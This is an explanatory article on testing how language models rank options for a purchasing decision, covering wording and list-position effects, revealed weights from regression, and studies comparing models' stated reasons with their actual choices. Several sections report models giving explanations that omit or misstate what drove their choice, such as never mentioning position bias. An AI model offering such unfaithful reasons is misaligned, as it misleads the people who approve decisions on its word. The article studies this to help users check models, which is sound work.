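Some apparent instability comes from the way researchers score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same benchmark questions in 12 wordings. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the wordings. That figure came from a common automatic method, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. When another model read the replies and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to about half a point.

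This is a good reason to distrust some older reports of extreme sensitivity to wording, but it doesn't show that individual answers are stable. People who checked a sample of the replies gave the same verdict for all 12 wordings on 73% of the questions. Gains and losses can cancel out over a whole benchmark, but they can't for a company that asks a single question to choose a service.

The criticism also doesn't explain the position effects in the shopping studies, because the models there had to put a product in a cart or name one of two options. It does apply to a company that extracts winners with a script. A careless script might record A from the reply "A is the most accurate, but C is the best choice". Asking the model to put only the winner on the last line, and reading any unusual replies, should prevent most of these errors.

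The wording of the options may matter more than the wording of the request. In their audit, Buecheler and colleagues gave GPT-4o one product described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and another with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The two sentences give the same information, but the first could offset a 22.3% higher price. The change in wording had no effect on Llama 3.3 70B or Jev.

For the company, this means describing every service in the same form. If the table gives C's reliability as 99.5%, it shouldn't give A's as a 3% failure rate. Removing sellers' claims before asking for a ranking is also sensible, unless popularity is a criterion. With GPT-4o, a claim that a product was a bestseller with over 10,000 customers could make up for a price about 13% higher.

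Rewording the request had a smaller effect but still changed some results. Across four versions, the price equivalent of the bestseller claim ranged from 10.2% to 17.7%. The "keep it" wording ranked above the bestseller claim in three versions and below it in one.

### What averaging over orders repairs

If position bias affects the ranking, the company can ask the question several times with the services listed in different orders and combine the answers. This works well when each position gives the same advantage to whichever service occupies it.

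For example, suppose a model would choose C over B 62% of the time without any position bias. Being listed first multiplies a service's odds by 7.4. The model then chooses C 92% of the time when C is first and 18% of the time when B is first, which averages to 55%. C still comes out ahead, but the average understates its lead.

If the bias is so strong that the model always picks the first service, the average is exactly 50%, which hides the preference for C. The company should therefore keep the results for each order, since an even split could mean either that the model has no preference or that position decides every choice.

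Averaging over both orders also doesn't remove the effect of position when position changes how the model responds to other information. In the audit, the sentence "Only a few left in stock" could offset a 6.1% higher price when the product was listed first, but only a 0.9% higher price when it was listed second. The combined figure of 1.6% describes an even mix of the two orders and doesn't predict the effect in either one.

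Using every possible order would remove the effect of order completely, but this is impractical for long lists, since ten options have more than 3.6 million orders. Rotating the list takes only ten calls and puts each option in each position once.

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, suggest that order effects are also larger with longer lists. They tested ten models that, like Jev, choose from a list of options. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, label selection and steps on websites, all with known correct answers. The worst-case accuracy of OpenAI's Decisions API was 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options, but only 44.2% with 151.

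Part of that drop comes from the measure. A question counts as correct in the worst case only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested, and the researchers tested as many orders as there were options. A model with an independent 1% chance of error in each order would be correct in all 4 orders 96% of the time, but in all 151 orders only 22% of the time. A fairer way to compare short and long lists is to measure how often two orders of the same list give different answers.

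People who run their own models can also use tree attention, which makes the model process each option separately. In the same study, adding it to an existing model removed order effects and lowered average accuracy by only 1.1 points. Chatbot users can't make that change, but they can cover every order of A, B and C with only six requests.

### Stable rankings that are wrong

All six tests compare a model's answers with each other, not with the facts or the company's preferences. The wrong reliability figure that put A first in the earlier example would put it first in every order and every run. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures also can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

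A model can also apply the wrong weights consistently. In the 17-model study, some models given a description of the shopper's priorities based their choice mainly on the attribute it mentioned and largely ignored the others. In the mock store, telling GPT-4.1 that the user was price-sensitive made its response to price almost six times as strong and cut its response to ratings by 45%.

Someone who calls themselves price-sensitive might still pay $5 more for a much better product. A model that interprets "price-sensitive" as "always choose the cheapest" would produce a very stable ranking but recommend the wrong product to that person.

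A model that always returned C would pass all six stability tests, so the company also needs at least one test with a known answer, such as changing the weights so that B should win.

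## Checking whether the stated reasons match the choice

Even when a model's ranking is stable, its stated reasons may not be what produced the ranking. If the stated reason for choosing C is its reliability, a manager who cares mainly about reliability may approve the purchase without looking further, even if the model chose C because of something else.

Pan and colleagues found that GPT-6.1-sol often left out the premise behind its verdict. A premise that is stated but wrong is harder to notice than a missing one. To detect wrong premises, researchers estimate how much each criterion influences a model across many choices, then compare those estimates with the model's stated reasons.

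### Estimating revealed weights

The company can't estimate a model's revealed weights from its own three services. A is both the most accurate and the most expensive, so a model that picks it might care a lot about accuracy or very little about cost. The test needs invented services whose criteria vary independently:

1. Give each criterion three levels, from worst to best. Three criteria make 27 possible services and 162 pairs in which each service is better on something. Leave out the pairs with a dominant service, because they reveal little about trade-offs.
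2. Show each pair in both orders, using a new conversation each time (324 requests). Ask for a choice and the criterion that mattered most.
3. Set aside about a quarter of the pairs for testing, keeping both orders of each pair together.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the other choices.
5. Use it to predict the choices in the pairs set aside.

The regression has this form:

logit(p) = b₀ + Σ b_f d_f, summed over the criteria f

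Here p is the probability that the model chooses the first service listed, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The difference d_f is the number of levels by which the first service is better on criterion f, negative if it is worse. The coefficient b_f measures how much each level of advantage adds to the log odds. The constant b₀ measures any general preference for whichever service is listed first.

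The last step is essential because a regression produces coefficients even for a model that chooses at random. The fitted weights aren't worth interpreting if they predict new choices no better than a simple count of each service's advantages.

### From coefficients to a reason

Suppose the coefficients are 1.2 for accuracy, 0.4 for cost and 0.9 for reliability, and b₀ is 0. The first service in a pair is one level better on accuracy, one level worse on cost and two levels better on reliability.

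| Criterion | Coefficient | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.2 | +1 | +1.2 |
| Cost | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Reliability | 0.9 | +2 | +1.8 |
| Total | | | +2.6 |

The probability of choosing the first service is 1/(1 + e^−2.6), or about 0.93. Reliability contributes most to this choice, even though accuracy has the largest coefficient, because the two services differ more on reliability. Making them equally reliable would lower the probability to 0.69, while making them equally accurate would lower it only to 0.80. An explanation that cited accuracy would match the model's heaviest weight in general but would give the wrong reason for this choice.

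Dividing the coefficients by their sum, 2.5, gives weights of 0.48, 0.16 and 0.36. This works here because every criterion has the same number of levels. If those levels span the company's own scales, the revealed weights give totals of 0.680 for C, 0.588 for B and 0.568 for A.

That is the same order as under the company's weights of 0.5/0.3/0.2, so the ranking alone wouldn't show that the model gives cost only about half the intended weight. But if C's price rose from $25 to $32, B would win under the company's weights, by 0.589 to 0.582, while the model would still choose C.

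### How often the named reason matches

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, ran this kind of test on four model families, each with and without thinking. The models chose between two drugs, two community policies or two software tools. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, such as a drug's efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The goals, such as the best five-year outcome for patients, were deliberately open to interpretation, so there was no correct answer to look up.

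For each model and subject, the researchers fitted a regression to choices on 400 pairs and tested it on another 100. They asked about every pair three times in each of four layouts. They then compared the attribute the model named as most important with the fitted driver, the attribute that contributed most to the regression's predicted choice.

The regressions predicted 80.4% of the choices, compared with 69.2% for equal weights and 63.4% for counting advantages. The named attribute matched the fitted driver in only 61.0% of cases. The table averages the results over the three subjects.

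| Model | Choices predicted, without / with thinking | Named attribute matched, without / with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87% / 86% | 70% / 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 83% / 80% | 48% / 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83% / 82% | 60% / 69% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77% / 65% | 56% / 44% |

Thinking improved the match between stated reasons and choices for the first three models on all three subjects. The match got worse for Ministral on all three, but its thinking version is a separately trained model whose choices were also harder to predict. The GPT-5 models used only low reasoning effort in the thinking condition, so the study doesn't show how well current models explain choices they have reasoned about at length.

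The 61.0% figure probably makes the explanations look worse than they were. The fitted driver always supports the option the regression predicted, so when the model chose the other option, any sensible reason for that choice counted as a mismatch. If the models always named an advantage of the option they chose, the match rate when the regression predicted the choice correctly was about 76%, with about 91% for GPT-5-mini with thinking and 58% for GPT-5-nano without thinking.

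Those rates should be compared with chance, because an option often has only one or two advantages to name. With randomly drawn levels, a model that named one of its choice's advantages at random would match the driver between 59% and 77% of the time. The rate would be 59% if the model always chose the option with more advantages, and 77% if the number of advantages didn't affect its choice. GPT-5-mini with thinking clearly did better than this, but GPT-5-nano without thinking did not.

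The attributes the models named did depend on the task, though. When Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label border, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

### Changing the attribute to test the reason

A mismatch could also mean that the regression is wrong and the model's explanation is right. Freedman and Toni tested this in three of their settings by removing attributes and asking the model again. In 314 cases, the attribute the model had named differed from the one that drove its choice according to the regression.

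| Change | Fitted driver: choices that changed | Named attribute: choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set it to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

This is the study's best evidence against the stated reasons, because it doesn't depend on trusting the regression. If the models had usually named the attribute that mattered most, removing that attribute should have changed more choices than removing the fitted driver. Some choices would have changed anyway when the researchers repeated the question, but this should affect both columns about equally. The named attributes still had some influence, which means many of these explanations were incomplete rather than invented.

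The regression is an approximation, and its additive formula may pick the wrong driver if a model applies a veto, for instance by rejecting every drug with low safety. Freedman and Toni tried two more flexible formulas, which picked the same driver as the original in 96% and 93% of cases on the three main subjects. In a separate six-attribute test about a hospital's defences against cyberattacks, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B without thinking named the fitted driver in 64.4% and 56.0% of cases. The result therefore doesn't depend on one formula or one set of attributes.

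Close trade-offs exaggerate the mismatch. If reliability's coefficient in the worked case were 0.61, reliability would contribute 1.22 and accuracy 1.20, so a model that named accuracy would count as wrong over a difference too small to matter. In the quarter of cases where the top attribute's lead over the next was smallest, the model named an attribute other than the one that contributed most to its choice 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where the lead was largest. Part of that drop comes from easier questions, since the lead is largest when the chosen option has only one real advantage.

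### When a score table is an explanation

Freedman and Toni asked each model, in a new conversation, to score from 0 to 1 how decisive each attribute was. The highest-scoring attribute matched the fitted driver in 61.3% of cases. This was almost the same rate as when the model named a single attribute, although a table of scores looks more informative.

In the tables, the models also wrongly gave positive scores to attributes on which both options were equal. In three of the eight model settings, this happened almost 90% of the time, with an average score of about 0.3. The models seem to have confused an attribute's general importance with how much it mattered in that pair, the same mistake people make with importance weights.

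The tables also varied less between repeated requests than the direct answers did, although they were no better at identifying the driver.

A score table that a model writes to justify a choice may be a rationalisation. If a spreadsheet instead calculates the ranking from the table, the table does explain the ranking, because changing a score changes the total. The scores may still be wrong or biased.

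### What hotel recommendations leave out

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, compared models' stated reasons with their choices in a more familiar task. Twelve models, from small open ones to Claude Fable 5, recommended one of five invented hotels and gave a reason in a sentence or two. The researchers randomly varied seven features of each hotel and its place in the list, and collected 3,024 choices per model. For each feature, they measured how much a hotel's chance of being recommended changed between the feature's extreme levels, then calculated that change as a share of the total across features.

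| Feature | Change in chance of recommendation (percentage points) | Share of total influence |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating (4.7 instead of 3.9) | +31.6 | 35.7% |
| Price ($249 instead of $129) | −30.0 | 33.8% |
| Eco-certification | +11.6 | 13.1% |
| Number of reviews (2,100 instead of 45) | +8.3 | 9.4% |
| List position (last instead of first) | −3.7 | 4.1% |
| Hotel chain instead of independent | −1.8 | 2.0% |
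| Recent reviews | +1.6 | 1.7% |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 | 0.1% |

These shares depend on the levels the researchers chose. A wider range of prices would probably have increased the share for price, just as it would change a swing weight.

For each model, Baig and colleagues ranked the features by how often the model's stated reasons mentioned them and by how much they influenced its choices. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.59 to 0.85. But list position appeared in no more than 0.7% of the reasons, while the hotel's brand, which influenced choices less, appeared in up to 55% of one model's reasons. The reasons also rarely cited the number of reviews.

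The explanations' failure to mention position is the more serious fault. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, being listed first raised an option's chance of being chosen by about 26 percentage points, nearly as much as having the best guest rating did across all twelve models. Position effects in shopping agents are well documented, but a user who read only the explanations would not learn about them.

The figures for brand are less conclusive. The 55% comes from a single model, while the 2.0% share is an average over the whole panel, and that model may have given brand more weight than the others did. A reason can also mention that a hotel is independent just to describe it, and counting keywords doesn't distinguish such a description from a claim about what decided the choice.

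A high correlation wouldn't prove the individual explanations were right, either. A model that cited rating and price every time would do fairly well on this measure, even if it had chosen a particular hotel for its eco-certification. Freedman and Toni's choice-by-choice comparison is stricter. Two of the hotel study's three researchers work for Fandaqah, a travel company that also provided the computing resources.

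### Gaps created by the question

Some reported gaps between stated and actual preferences come partly from asking two different questions. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about general principles, then gave them specific choices. The share of answers that followed a principle differed between the general questions and the specific choices by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini. But one general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching choice, the model played Peter, who earns $80,000, and had to say which of two women he liked. The answers to these two questions could differ without contradicting each other.

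How well stated preferences match choices also depends on which answers the model is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models and found that stated preferences matched forced choices much better when the models could say they had no preference. When they could also decline to make the choices, so many did that the correlation fell to around zero or below. A forced choice between two nearly equal services may likewise produce a "preference" that the model would not otherwise express.

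How accurate people's stated priorities appear can also depend on how researchers measure the attributes. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people's stated priorities for AI responses had almost no relation to their ratings when the researchers measured the attributes from features of the text, but a positive relation when they used other participants' impressions of the same attributes. This is a good reason to test a model with explicit levels, such as 85% and 92% accuracy, before testing it with whole product descriptions.

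### Models that can report their weights

A model's explanations of its choices can be accurate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices made on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a condo. Each character had random weights, positive or negative, on five attributes, so no one could guess the preferences. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights.

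The researchers then estimated the weights behind each model's new choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute, so it could not infer its preferences from its earlier answers.

| Correlation between reported and revealed weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original models, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
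| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports rule out common sense as the main explanation. Training on correct reports also made the models better at reporting how they chose for new characters, where they relied on preferences they already had. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

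These results are compatible with the mismatches that Freedman and Toni found. A model can report its general weights fairly accurately but still name the wrong attribute for a particular pair.

A model's good choices are not evidence that its explanations are accurate, since the two abilities can develop at different times. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models. Early in training, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter model already correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained it to report. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose about as well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

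Atkinson and colleagues also examined the internal workings of 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair had learned the same preferences and chose equally well, but only one accurately reported the weights behind its choices. In the accurate models, the parts that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting (average similarity 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate models). Researchers may eventually be able to use this overlap to check a model's reasons without relying on its answers, but they would need access to the model's internal workings, which chatbot users don't have.

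A model can report its weights accurately without observing its own decision. Plunkett and colleagues accept that the training may simply have taught the models to describe themselves correctly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, praise the experiment's controls but say that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge. For a company that only wants to know a model's usual weights, the source of an accurate report matters little. It matters more for a single recommendation, because stored knowledge about how the model usually chooses might miss an unusual influence, such as a seller's claim in one product description.

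### Revealed weights in use

Revealed weights are useful even without stated reasons to compare them with, because they show how a model will choose when the user doesn't specify the trade-off. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) estimated these weights from 240 choices between Hong Kong hotel rooms and converted them into money. A model's willingness to pay for a feature is the feature's coefficient divided by the strength of the model's response to each extra dollar of price.

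The implied amounts for access to the hotel club were HK$1,874 for Llama 3.3 70B, HK$1,349 for GPT-4o and HK$849 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An earlier study of hotel guests found HK$437. Part of the excess arose because the prompt described the club in more detail than the other features. Removing the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails cut Llama's figure to HK$864. A company comparing services should therefore describe each criterion at similar length.

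Information about the user had much larger effects. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's implied value for club access rose to HK$92,562, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. The calculation divides by the effect of price on the model's choices, so it produces absurd amounts when that effect is close to zero. When the prompt described a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, so the researchers couldn't estimate its other weights.

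The method also failed for several small models, some of which always chose the first option or appeared to prefer higher prices. Reusens and colleagues left those estimates out.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) is the largest comparison, with 28 models and profiles of 179 real New York hotels. Five models picked the first hotel so often that their choices revealed no usable weights. Among the rest, given the same options, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

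Kireyev separates how consistently a model chooses from what it prefers. If all three coefficients in the worked case doubled, the probability of choosing the first service would rise from 0.93 to 0.99, but the weights would stay at 0.48/0.16/0.36. More capable models generally chose more consistently, but capability didn't predict whether they favoured price or quality. At a reference price of $250 a night, the implied value of one extra point on a ten-point review scale was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. Switching to a cheaper model in the same family can therefore change which option ranks first, as well as how often the model makes mistakes.

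The dollar amounts are less dependable than the ranking of the models. Asking Phi-4 Mini to reason before answering cut the value it placed on a review point from $1,020 to $147, but the ranking of the six models that Kireyev retested stayed broadly similar across prompt formats. The company should therefore estimate weights with the same prompt and settings that it will use for the real decision.

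A weighted sum can fit a model's scores well and still hide important details. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash give a score out of 10 to each of 172,800 combinations of invented freelancers and projects. A weighted sum of the freelancers' characteristics explained 90% of the variation in the scores. Too little experience lowered a freelancer's score by up to 2.25 points, having no reputation on the platform lowered it by 1.2 points, and having very different skills lowered it by 0.7 points.

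Gemini deducted points for daily rates above the client's offer and also for rates below it, sometimes with the explanation that a low rate might indicate limited experience. Hoffmann and colleagues found this because they estimated a separate effect for each rate. A single coefficient for cost would have averaged the two penalties and made it look as if price hardly mattered.

The weights also differed between groups. Names that sounded female or Arabic had almost no effect on the average score, but Gemini penalised men with Arabic names more for having no reputation on the platform and less for lacking experience. Both differences were less than a tenth of a point. When the researchers asked for a ranking instead of separate scores, skills and demographic characteristics had more influence. An employer that checked only the scoring prompt could miss a bias in the ranking.

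### Checking one recommendation

The company doesn't need hundreds of requests to check a single explanation. If it has told the model to use weights of 0.5/0.3/0.2, it can calculate what each criterion should contribute to C's lead:

| Criterion | C compared with A | C compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.133 | +0.100 |
| Cost | +0.113 | −0.075 |
| Reliability | +0.100 | +0.020 |
| Total | +0.079 | +0.045 |

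C beats B mainly on accuracy and beats A mainly on cost, with reliability close behind. An explanation that cites only reliability, C's most obvious strength, leaves out the largest advantage in both comparisons. Because the main reason for choosing C depends on the alternative, a precise explanation has to name that alternative.

To test a claim that C beats B because of its reliability, the company can ask again with both services at 99.0% reliability. C should still win, by 0.025. The company can then restore the original reliability figure and lower C's accuracy to B's 85%, in which case B should win by 0.055. If the model picks C in the first test and B in the second, accuracy was the real reason. As in the stability tests, the company should run each version about ten times.

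The same test gives a different result for A and C. A would come out ahead if the two options were equal on either cost or reliability, so a model that named either one would be giving a good reason, but a complete explanation would mention both.

If the company calculates the ranking in a spreadsheet, the contributions table already explains the result. A model can turn the table into a paragraph for the managers, which someone can check against the figures in a minute.
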